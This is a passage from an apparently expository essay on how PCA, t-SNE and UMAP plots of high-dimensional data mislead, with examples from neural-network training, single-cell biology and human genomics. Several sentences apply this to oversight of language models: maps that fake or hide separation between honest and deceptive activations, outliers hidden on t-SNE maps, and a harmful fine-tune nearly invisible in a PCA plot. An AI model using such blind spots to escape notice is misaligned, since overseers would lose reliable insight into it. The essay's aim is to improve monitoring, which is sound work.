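x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t,

where the steps are independent and have mean zero. Suppose their mean squared length is 1 and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The steps are then nearly perpendicular to each other, and the Pythagorean theorem gives

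|x_t − x_s|² ≈ |t − s|.

The right-hand side has no random terms, so all such walks of the same length have practically the same distances between their positions and therefore give the same PCA plot.

To find the components for T positions, we need lists of T numbers that the matrix of centred dot products only rescales. For lists with mean zero, the inverse of this matrix is a simple operation: it replaces each number by twice itself minus its two neighbours, or at either end by itself minus its only neighbour. A cosine wave keeps its shape under this operation, because

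2cos(at) − cos(a(t−1)) − cos(a(t+1)) = 2(1 − cos a)·cos(at).

The waves that also fit at both ends have a = πk/T for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Inverting the factor 2(1 − cos a) gives the eigenvalues,

λ_k = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/T))) ≈ T²/(π²k²).

The squared distances of all positions from their mean add up to about T²/6. Dividing by this total gives the explained variance of component k,

6/(π²k²).

The first component of a random walk therefore holds 61 per cent of the variance, and the first two together hold 76 per cent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same formula in more steps and round the second figure to 80 per cent. Saving the weights less often does not change these figures, because the sequence of every hundredth position in a random walk is also a random walk.

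Li's range of 40 to 90 per cent includes the random walk's 76 per cent. A training path at the bottom of the range is spread over more dimensions than a random walk, so the figures alone do not show that training is unusually low-dimensional. A random walk has no loss surface, so explained variance can be high without wide convex regions.

The plot is as misleading as the number. The walk's position along component k follows the wave cos(πkt/T), with a height proportional to 1/k. Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings back and forth at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The first two components give a parabola, the first and third an S-shaped curve, and the second and third a curve that crosses itself. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the walk's position along each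 of the first five components mostly differed from the predicted wave by less than the width of the plotted line. The result also holds for steps that are not Gaussian or are larger in some directions than others, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

All the steps in the walk are equally long, but the parabola seems to start slowly, speed up, turn a corner halfway and slow down again. Someone who took it for a training run could easily read these changes as stages of training. The path seems slow at both ends because a cosine wave is flat there, and the corner falls halfway between whatever start and end points the viewer chose. Applying PCA to only the first half of the walk would move the corner to the quarter mark. A real change in a training run should stay at the same step when the analyst changes the window.

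The same formulas show that little of the walk's movement is visible, because each component contains an equal share of the squared length of the steps, 1/(T − 1), regardless of how much variance it holds.

| Components kept, 1,000 positions | Share of the variance of the positions | Share of the squared length of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 95% | 1.2% |
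| 66 | 99% | 6.6% |

PCA keeps slow changes, which carry the walk far from its mean, and discards nearly everything that happens from one step to the next.

### Real networks and random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained two real models, a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50-v2 on ImageNet. The linear classifier reached 29.1 per cent accuracy on held-out images after 10,000 steps, and ResNet-50-v2 reached 71.46 per cent after 150,000. They recorded the weights at every step for the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, and every 100 steps over the whole run. ResNet-50-v2 has about 25 million weights, too many for PCA at this scale, so they first used a random projection to reduce the weights to 30,000 dimensions.

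The ResNet's explained variances matched those of a random walk, except that the first component explained more, especially at the end of training. Its projected paths were almost identical to those of a random walk but turned slightly outward at the tips of the parabola. A random walk with drift, in which every step also includes a small constant push in one direction, produces this pattern.

The ResNet classified most of the images correctly, so it did learn something despite the resemblance. PCA is sensitive to drift. If each of T steps includes a push in the same direction, μ times as long as a random step, the pushes add μ²T/2 times as much variance as all the random steps together. Over 1,500 steps, a push 3.7 per cent as long as a random step adds as much variance as the noise does. The evidence of consistent movement in these plots is therefore the amount by which the first component's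 share of the variance exceeds 61 per cent. The curves in the later components add little evidence, because noise produces them too.

The linear model behaved differently. It began with more directed movement than a random walk, but by the middle of training its variance was more evenly spread over the components after the first. This resembles a random walk in a bowl, where each step also includes a pull towards the centre:

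x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t.

A walk that starts at the centre first moves as if there were no bowl. After about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the noise, and the walk stays about 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the centre. With α = 0.001, this happens after about 500 steps, at a distance of about 22 step lengths. In a very high-dimensional space, the walk practically never returns to the centre, even though the centre is the minimum. A PCA plot of fewer than 500 steps would look much like a free random walk, and the bowl would not be visible.

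If the bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the shallow ones come to dominate the PCA plot, because the walk can travel furthest along them.

### Large gradients that do not reduce the loss

The gradient tends to point in quite different directions from the ones that dominate the training path. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that, from early in training, the gradient lies mostly within the few directions of highest curvature, the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. They suggested that learning may happen in this subspace. If so, a step using only the part of the gradient in the subspace should reduce the loss about as much as a step using the full gradient, provided that the loss is approximately linear over a single step.

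Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this directly. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Their method was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The dominant subspace contained as many Hessian eigenvectors as the task had classes, ten for the images and two for the sentences. At each step they measured

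χ = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient and P projects it onto the dominant subspace. Once a running average of χ passed 0.95, they continued training in two ways. One version kept only the dominant part of each update, and the other kept only the rest, which they call the bulk. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

When training used only the dominant part, the training loss stopped falling and in the long run slowly rose, but with only the bulk it fell about as well as in ordinary training. The networks still had more to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer. At a χ of 0.95, the part of the gradient outside the subspace is 31 per cent as long as the whole gradient, rather than 5 per cent, because lengths combine by the Pythagorean theorem.

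A loss with two weights reproduces the effect:

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

This is a valley with steep walls in x and a gently sloping floor in y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the slope is 10 across the valley and 0.5 along it, so χ is 0.999, but the y term accounts for 71 per cent of the loss. With the step size of 0.0001 that Song and colleagues used, each noise-free step shrinks x by 10 per cent and y by 0.01 per cent. The weights soon reach the valley floor, but noise from the small batches keeps pushing them off it, so most of the gradient still lies across the valley. Updates confined to x correct for this noise but don't move the weights along the valley.

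The cause of the alignment supports this account. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the whole training set, which removes the noise, χ quickly fell to near zero, and it quickly returned to near one when they switched back. The two kinds of training followed almost the same path through weight space, so the gradient's direction at a given moment indicated very little about where the network was heading. With large step sizes, the gradient aligned with the steep directions even without batch noise, because the weights bounced between the valley walls, and the dominant part again failed to reduce the loss.

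Later experiments mostly agree. *DOME* (2025) reports that removing the dominant part at every step did not slow training on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and slightly raised accuracy at a given step. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the bulk part up or down changed training speed markedly, while scaling the dominant part had little effect. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) confirms both of Song's main results but finds that training with the bulk alone often becomes unstable at larger learning rates. So the dominant part may help keep training stable even when it does not reduce the loss. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) proves for quadratic losses that, if the steep and flat curvatures differ enough, there is a range of step sizes for which noisy steps in the steep directions raise the expected loss and steps in the flat directions lower it.

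These experiments show that a few directions can contain nearly all of the gradient but almost none of its useful effect. Similarly, a PCA plot could explain 95 per cent of the variance in a training path and still miss the learning. The experiments did not test this, because none of them projected onto the principal components of the path.

### Random views hide structure and searched views invent it

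PCA is one of many ways to choose a low-dimensional view of data. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, showed that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look approximately Gaussian if, roughly, the points have similar lengths and most pairs are nearly perpendicular. Along a random direction, each point's coordinate is then close to a draw from the same normal distribution, and the coordinates of different points are nearly independent. The histogram is therefore close to a bell curve for any arrangement that meets these conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives corresponding bounds for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

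Suppose 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions form two equal groups whose centres are 10 apart, and the spread within each group is 1 in every direction. Projected onto the line through the centres, the groups do not overlap. Projected onto a random direction, the centres are on average only 0.08 apart, and the two groups look like a single bell curve. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) warns against believing that data are Gaussian because several projections "look normal".

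PCA would find the gap between these two groups, because the variance is about 26 in that direction and 1 in every other. But the first component would explain only about 0.3 per cent of the total variance, because the total includes 9,999 other directions. That is far less than the 61 per cent for the random walk, even though the gap is a real and important structure and the random walk has none.

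Projection pursuit, the search through many projections for an interesting one, has the opposite weakness. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied it on pure Gaussian noise with n points in p dimensions, as both n and p grow.

| Dimensions per point, p/n | What the projections of pure noise can look like |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Some projection comes close to any distribution at all |
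| Settles at a positive number | Various non-Gaussian shapes are possible, depending on the ratio, but not every distribution |
| Shrinks to zero | All projections look Gaussian |

The first row follows from counting equations. To give 100 points chosen coordinates along one axis, an analyst must solve 100 equations, one for each point. In 10,000 dimensions the axis has 10,000 adjustable components, so the unknowns far outnumber the equations. With two such axes, the analyst can arrange 100 points of noise into a ring, a spiral or two clusters. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study which shapes remain possible when the number of points grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

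Language-model activation data often has many more dimensions than points, so noise alone can produce striking projections. For example, an analyst who records one activation vector for each of 200 prompts, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, has about 20 dimensions per point. If the analyst tries many projections and publishes the most striking one, its pattern may be due to noise. Bickel and colleagues found that, for large samples, this problem disappears if each axis uses only a few of the original variables. Analysts can also address it by collecting more points.

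PCA chooses directions by their variance, not by the shape they produce in a plot. For 200 points of independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, the first component would hold about 0.7 per cent of the variance. It holds 61 per cent for the random walk because the walk's points are ordered, and each shares nearly all its steps with the one before.

### Phantom curves

Any data that change smoothly over time or space can have the same effect. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a 2023 paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations". Shinn applied PCA to two kinds of signal common in neuroscience, those that vary smoothly and brief ones that occur at slightly different times. In both cases the components were waves, although nothing in the data oscillated.

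*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped burst z(t), with its own strength a_i. One component then describes all the neurons. But if researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, the bursts begin at slightly different times τ_i, and each response becomes approximately

a_i·z(t) + a_i·τ_i·z′(t).

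The second term contains the slope of the burst, which is positive while the burst rises and negative while it falls. It appears in PCA as a second component that swings up and then down, and larger shifts add a third component with one more swing. These extra components come from imperfect timing, but a researcher could mistake them for separate processes in the brain.

PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so it cannot distinguish datasets that have the same one. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all with the same principal components. They also note that jPCA, a related method that looks for rotations in neural activity, can find ones that do not exist.

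The activations of a language model can also be ordered, by layer. Most language models are transformers, which have skip connections that add up the layers' outputs just as a random walk adds up its steps. The LessWrong essay *the purposeful drunkard* argues that a researcher who plots activations from layer to layer and sees a random walk has found no pattern in how the model processes the data. If the 32 layers of a model added equally long, unrelated updates, a PCA plot of the 33 successive states would show a parabola and explain 76 per cent of the variance. A smooth arc from the first layer to the last is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation passes through stages. A fair comparison would be with a random walk that keeps the length of each real update and randomises its direction.

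A ring can be much better evidence if the researcher predicts its order in advance. Suppose a model's activations for the names of the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. Twelve points can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. The ring shows that the model represents neighbouring months similarly, including December and January. But PCA produces a ring from almost any data in which similarity declines smoothly as months get further apart around the year. To find out whether the model uses the ring to calculate dates, the researcher would have to move an activation around it and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

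### When PCA is trustworthy

PCA works best on independent points from a roughly Gaussian cloud, with far more points than dimensions. The covariance matrix then describes the whole shape of the cloud, and Dyer and Kording call PCA the ideal technique for such data. With other data, the explained variance still correctly describes the points in the plot, but whether it means anything more depends on how much variance PCA would explain in noise of the same kind.

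Parallel analysis, which SOCR lists among the ways to choose the number of components, is a standard check. It compares each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same size and keeps the components whose eigenvalues are larger. The usual random data consist of independent points, and this comparison fails for training paths. For 1,000 independent Gaussian points in 10,000 dimensions, the first component holds about 0.17 per cent of the variance. The first component of a structureless random walk of the same size holds about 350 times that share, so the walk would easily pass the check. A path has to be compared with another path, such as a random walk with the same step lengths.

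It is also useful to test the components on checkpoints that were not used to compute them. But if an analyst computes the components from every second checkpoint and tests them on the others, even a random walk passes, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their steps. It is better to compute the first component from the first half of training and measure how much of the movement in the second half is along it. A random walk in a high-dimensional space would show almost no movement along that component in the second half.

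The result also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, but it multiplies the variance of the enlarged layer by 100. The first component may then describe only that layer.

Even a PCA plot that omits nothing can hide a dangerous change, because PCA ranks directions by how far apart the points lie along them, not by their effect on behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that the official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B was more than 2,000 times as far from the original as the version fine-tuned on harmful data. Three points always lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot of the original and these two versions explains 100 per cent of the variance. But if the plot filled a screen 2,000 pixels wide, the harmful version would be less than one pixel from the original.

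## Cluster maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

PCA keeps the long distances in a set of points and loses many of the short ones, whereas neighbour embeddings give priority to the short ones. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced one such method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), in 2008, and another, UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), followed in 2018. The maps usually show compact islands of points separated by empty space. The islands often correspond to groups in the data, as people tend to assume. The width of the space between two islands is a very poor guide to the distance between the groups, though people tend to read it as a measure of how much the groups differ.

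### How t-SNE places the points

Suppose the data are n points x₁ to xₙ in the full space. A t-SNE program finds positions y₁ to yₙ for them in the plane as follows.

1. It converts distances into affinities. The affinity of point i for point j is

 p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|²/2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−|x_i − x_k|²/2σ_i²).

 Close points get most of the affinity, and the affinities of point i for all the others add up to 1.
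2. It chooses the width σ_i separately for each point, so that the entropy of the point's affinities, in bits, equals log₂ρ. The user sets ρ, which is called the perplexity.
3. It averages the two affinities of each pair: P_ij = (p(i|j) + p(j|i))/2n.
4. It computes affinities in the plane with a different formula:

 Q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹.

5. It moves the points in the plane, in many small steps, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities, Σ P_ij log(P_ij/Q_ij). This sum is zero if they match exactly. It usually has many local minima, so the final map can depend on the starting positions.

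A point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so the perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. To reach that number, the program uses a small σ_i where points are dense and a large one where they are sparse. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally dense on the map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists this loss of density information among the known distortions of both t-SNE and UMAP.

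The KL divergence penalises drawing neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant points close together. If P_ij is 0.01 and Q_ij is only 0.0001, the pair adds about 0.046 to the sum. If the values are swapped, the pair subtracts about 0.0005. Drawing distant points close together increases the sum only indirectly, because all the Q_ij add up to 1 and a higher value for one pair leaves less for the others.

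The formula for the plane also stretches gaps, because its affinities fall off much more slowly with distance. In the full space, a pair 3.0σ apart has a hundredth of the affinity of a pair at distance zero, and a pair 4.3σ apart has a ten-thousandth. To match these ratios in the plane, the pairs must be 10 and 100 units apart, so the larger distance goes from 1.4 times the smaller to ten times. The stretching is deliberate, since a plane has too little room for all the points that can be moderately close to a given point in many dimensions.

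Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, include a case with an exact solution. Half of the points sit at one spot and the other half at another spot, one unit away. In the best map each half is again a single dot, and the gap between the dots is

√(exp(1/2σ²) − 1).

With 100 points at each spot, a perplexity of 135 gives a gap of about 3 on the map, and a perplexity of 105 gives a gap of about 10. The size of the gap in the original data has no effect. If that gap were ten times as wide, the program would set σ ten times as large and draw the same map.

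UMAP works similarly to t-SNE but uses different formulas. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and weights each link by the neighbour's distance minus the distance to the closest neighbour. It then pulls linked points together in the plane and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

### Real clusters usually appear on the map

Several theorems support the use of t-SNE for finding clusters. Bergam and colleagues summarise proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE shows clusters as separate groups if the clusters in the data are well separated and roughly spherical. One of the proofs also covers other single-peaked shapes, as long as the clusters are far enough apart.

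In the blog post *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, the statistician Rafael Irizarry (2024) applied UMAP to 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The map showed ten clusters, one for each digit, with some images misplaced. Irizarry notes that a two-dimensional linear view could hardly separate the digits this well.

The guarantees depend on the separation between clusters, though. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which t-SNE did not faithfully show the known clusters in real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. These datasets did not meet the conditions of the theorems. The data may therefore contain clusters even if a map shows none.

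An overseer who sees separate clusters, for example one for honest and one for deceptive answers, usually wants to infer that the model's activations are well separated in the full space. That inference requires the converse of the theorems.

### Adding a constant to all squared distances

This inference fails because of a simple property of the affinities. Add the same constant C to every squared distance between two different points. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

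exp(−(d² + C)/2σ_i²) = exp(−d²/2σ_i²) · exp(−C/2σ_i²).

The last factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities stay the same, so t-SNE can produce the same maps from them.

Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 9 if they belong to different clusters. Adding 1,000 to both gives 1,001 and 1,009. Bergam and colleagues' main measure is the silhouette score, which can summarise this change. A point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean strong clusters, and a score of 0 means none.

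| Two equal, large clusters | Original data | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 1,009 |
| Ratio of the two distances | 3 | 1.004 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Share of the variance that lies between the clusters | 80% | 0.4% |

Both datasets give the same t-SNE map.

Moving each point a distance s along an axis that no other point uses has exactly this effect, because it adds 2s² to every squared distance between points. To add 1,000, s must be about 22.4. In a language model, such an axis could represent whatever is peculiar to one prompt, such as its names, numbers and choice of words.

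Independent noise has nearly the same effect, because in many dimensions the noise vectors of different points have almost the same length and are almost perpendicular. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between the points became more alike, but the t-SNE map looked much the same. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this insensitivity may help to filter out noise.

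The clusters in the shifted data are also real. Their centres are still about 2.8 units apart, and each point's neighbours are still in the same order of distance. Along the line through the two centres, the groups are practically as distinct as before. But the difference between the groups accounts for most of the variation in the original data and hardly any in the shifted data, and a reader cannot tell from the map which is the case.

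### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset with clusters has impostors, which are datasets with the same t-SNE maps but a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. To construct one, they scale down the squared distances between points until the largest is a small number ε, add 1 to each, and compute points with these new squared distances. All squared distances in the impostor then lie between 1 and 1 + ε.

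They did this for a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The maps of the real and the impostor data were almost impossible to tell apart. The difference was obvious in a plot of all the pairwise distances, where the impostor's clusters were much fainter.

People often reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE. PCA removes part of the added distance, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In tests with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different cluster strengths.

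UMAP gave similar maps for the real and the impostor cells, but the clusters changed position, probably because UMAP uses distances rather than squared distances. For a large constant C, the new distance √(d² + C) is about √C + d²/(2√C). Subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbour removes the √C, and what remains depends on d² instead of d. The neighbours stay in the same order, but their weights change somewhat.

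t-SNE is also unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues began with 200 points at exactly equal distances, an arrangement that no flat map can show. They then changed the squared distances in several different ways, by no more than 1 per cent, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps. UMAP was just as unstable on the same datasets. t-SNE can produce any of its possible maps of 200 points from data this close to uniform, because shrinking a dataset and adding 1 to its squared distances makes the distances nearly equal without changing the map.

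The team computed these small changes to produce particular maps, and ordinary measurement error would be very unlikely to produce a particular map. The result still matters for activations because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so the visible structure in a map of such data may depend on differences of less than 1 per cent.

### One added point and many hidden outliers

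A single extra point can erase real clusters from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. In further tests, one added point had the same effect on the t-SNE map even with 5,000 points.

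This happens because the mean of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to each point than the other points are. If every coordinate has variance 1, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000. The squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre is only about 2,000, and the mean of the whole dataset is not much farther away if the clusters are moderately separated. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of all 400 others and receives most of their affinity. At a perplexity of 1, it receives all their affinity, and Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE then cannot distinguish a dataset without clusters from one with a silhouette score of 0.42. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several such points changed the shape of its clusters considerably.

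Outliers, by contrast, can look less isolated on a t-SNE map than they are in the data. An overseer looking for rare, unusual behaviour would hope to see it as isolated dots. To measure how isolated a point is, Bergam and colleagues divide the width of the empty gap between the point and all the others by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that, for large datasets, this ratio cannot be much above 3.3 on any finished t-SNE map, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

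The limit comes from the first step of the method, which makes each point's affinities add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is extremely far away. After averaging, an outlier still has at least 1/(2n) of the total affinity, where n is the number of points. Its affinity on the map would be much smaller if it were placed far away, so the program pulls it towards the other points.

The team also tested this on a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, including 50 frauds, drawn from a set of 284,807 that included 492 frauds. The PCA plot kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, but the t-SNE map mixed the two together. UMAP also hides outliers, tending to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

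### Why a flat map must misplace neighbours

Some of these errors would remain even with a perfect program. Suppose two points on a map are neighbours if they are less than a distance r apart. A point on a flat map can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of each other, because among any six neighbours, two must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the point, and those two are less than r apart. But in the 2,000-dimensional example, the added point had 400 neighbours that were all much farther from each other than from it.

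Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study the general problem in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent the data as a graph that links every pair of neighbouring points, and ask how many dimensions a map needs for a reader to recover all the links. This is a modest requirement, because distances between non-neighbours can be distorted freely as long as the links remain recoverable. They cite a 1989 result by Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová for ordinary Euclidean space. With n points, where n is at least 37, all but a fraction 1/n of the possible graphs need at least n/15 dimensions. For 37 points this bound is about 2.5, so a plane is already too small for these graphs. For 10,000 points it is 667. Snoeck and colleagues prove a nearly identical bound that fails for an even smaller fraction of graphs, at most 2⁻ⁿ.

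These results are about typical graphs, and real data may be much easier to map. In a typical graph, a coin toss decides whether any two points are neighbours, so each of 10,000 points has about 5,000 neighbours. People who make t-SNE maps care about a few dozen at most. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the number of Euclidean dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Some graphs, such as a chain, a ring, or separate groups in which all points are neighbours of each other, fit easily into one or two dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how many neighbourhoods a flat map could preserve if it didn't have to preserve them all.

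They also prove a bound for maps in any kind of metric space, including curved ones. For exact recovery of a typical graph, the dimension must be at least

(log₂n − 2)/6.

Here dimension means doubling dimension, which depends on how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. By this measure a plane has dimension 3, because covering a disc takes at least seven discs of half the radius and eight are enough. The bound therefore rules out a plane only above about a million points. For graphs with 16 neighbours per point, a related bound in the paper rules out a plane only above roughly 20 million. For maps of ordinary size, the general bound describes how the difficulty grows but does not show that a particular map is wrong.

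The problem remains even when the data has clear clusters. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs in which links are more common within clusters than between them, and found that these too typically need a number of dimensions that grows with log n. This is consistent with the theorems in favour of t-SNE, because a map can put every point in the right cluster and still give it the wrong neighbours within that cluster.

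### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about this difference. Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, so each cell is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Papers in the field routinely show t-SNE or UMAP maps with a separate cluster for each cell type.

Chari and Pachter (2023) criticized this practice in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full space, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no cells in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, and at 0.7 the two sets share about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

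Chari and Pachter also measured how well the distances between cell types on the map, and the spread within each type, correlated with those in the full space. For comparison, they built Picasso, a neural network trained to arrange cells in any shape the user chooses while preserving distances as far as possible, and used it to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By these two measures, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as the t-SNE and UMAP maps, and sometimes more so. They concluded that such maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

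Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the elephant result on the same three datasets, but objected that both measures concern only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added four other measures.

| Measure | Question it answers | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
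| Correlation of distances between types (Chari and Pachter) | Are similar cell types close together? | Similar to the elephant or worse | PCA best |
| Correlation of spread within types (Chari and Pachter) | Do varied cell types take up more space? | Similar to the elephant or worse | PCA best |
| Neighbour recall | How many of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours are the true ones? | Between 15% and 40% | Below 5% |
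| Neighbour accuracy | Do a cell's neighbours on the map reveal its type? | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Silhouette score | Are the types compact and separate? | More than 0.3 higher | Lower |
| Adjusted mutual information | Does clustering the map recover the types? | More than 0.25 higher | Lower |

By both teams' figures, more than half of a cell's neighbours on the map are usually wrong, but Lause and colleagues show that these wrong neighbours are mostly of the same type as the cell. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know which types of cell a sample contains.

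One objection to the reply is that the type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which alone might explain why the maps agree with them. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same neighbour graph to both the clustering program and the mapping program, so the map is not an independent check on the clusters. Lause and colleagues addressed this with simulated cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

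Their silhouette scores are weaker evidence. The maps scored much higher than the original gene space, and Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. But t-SNE would also raise the score of an impostor dataset, so a high score shows that the types look separate on the map, not how separate they are in the data.

The teams also got different results when they predicted a cell's type from its neighbours. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from the map were consistently worse than predictions from higher-dimensional versions of the data, whereas Lause and colleagues found that predictions from the map were about as good or better. They used mostly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), so both findings may be correct.

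Chari and Pachter's best evidence concerns decisions that people base on the maps. In one test, they used two methods to merge two sets of pancreas cells. Both methods mixed the sets to a similar degree in the full space, but on the UMAP maps one seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. In another, they fitted UMAP to real cells and used it to map points drawn uniformly at random. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells. Anyone who adds new data to an existing map could be misled in the same way.

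Both teams advise against using map coordinates for further calculations. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, provided that researchers test those hypotheses in the full space by other means.

### The All of Us genome map

Readers of a published map usually can't run such tests. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2024) described the first 245,388 genomes from a US project that aims to collect health data and genomes from at least a million volunteers. For one figure, the team reduced the genomes with PCA, applied UMAP to the result, and coloured each person's dot by self-reported race. They coloured a second map by ethnicity, and a third panel showed each person's ancestry as a mixture of six components.

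Some readers took the distinct coloured clusters on the maps as proof that races are separate genetic groups. A post on the blog Jabberwocking said that the figure "made genetically similar population groups visible even to laymen". A comment quoted on another blog, Sandwalk (2024), called the clusters proof of clear genetic differences between races. The population geneticist Zach Hancock, who blamed the use of UMAP, replied there that human genetic variation does correlate with geography, but that there are no clear genetic differences between socially defined races.

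Geneticists had expected this reaction. In *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, Kozlov (2024) quotes Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who warned that many people would see such figures as support for the view that race and genetics are closely aligned. Kozlov reports that the figure also revived a long-standing debate among geneticists about how to discuss and depict race, ethnicity and ancestry.

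In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) later studied nearly the same data and found gradients of ancestry where the map had shown separate clusters. They analysed 230,016 unrelated participants with PCA and a program that estimates each person's ancestry proportions. Participants who identified as Black or African American were spread along a line between African and European reference samples. Those who identified as Hispanic or Latino filled nearly the whole triangle between African, European and Native American ancestry. About 93 per cent of the genetic variance was within the racial and ethnic groups.

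Gouveia and colleagues also explain why UMAP is a poor choice for this subject. When two populations mix, the frequencies of gene variants in their descendants are weighted averages of those in the two original populations. A group with half its ancestry from each therefore lies halfway along the straight line between them. A linear projection keeps that line straight, but UMAP can bend or break it.

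Irizarry reproduced the effect with public data on African Americans, Puerto Ricans, Britons, Spaniards and Yoruba people from Nigeria. The UMAP plot showed two distinct clusters for the US groups, with some Puerto Ricans in the mostly African American cluster and some African Americans in the other. On the PCA plot, both groups lay between the Europeans and the Yoruba and did not clearly separate into clusters.

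The same post shows UMAP separating 100 random points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. A map that looks the same on every run can still mislead. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) made 1,000 UMAP maps of another three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. The maps were almost identical, and all showed dense and empty areas that did not exist in the cloud.

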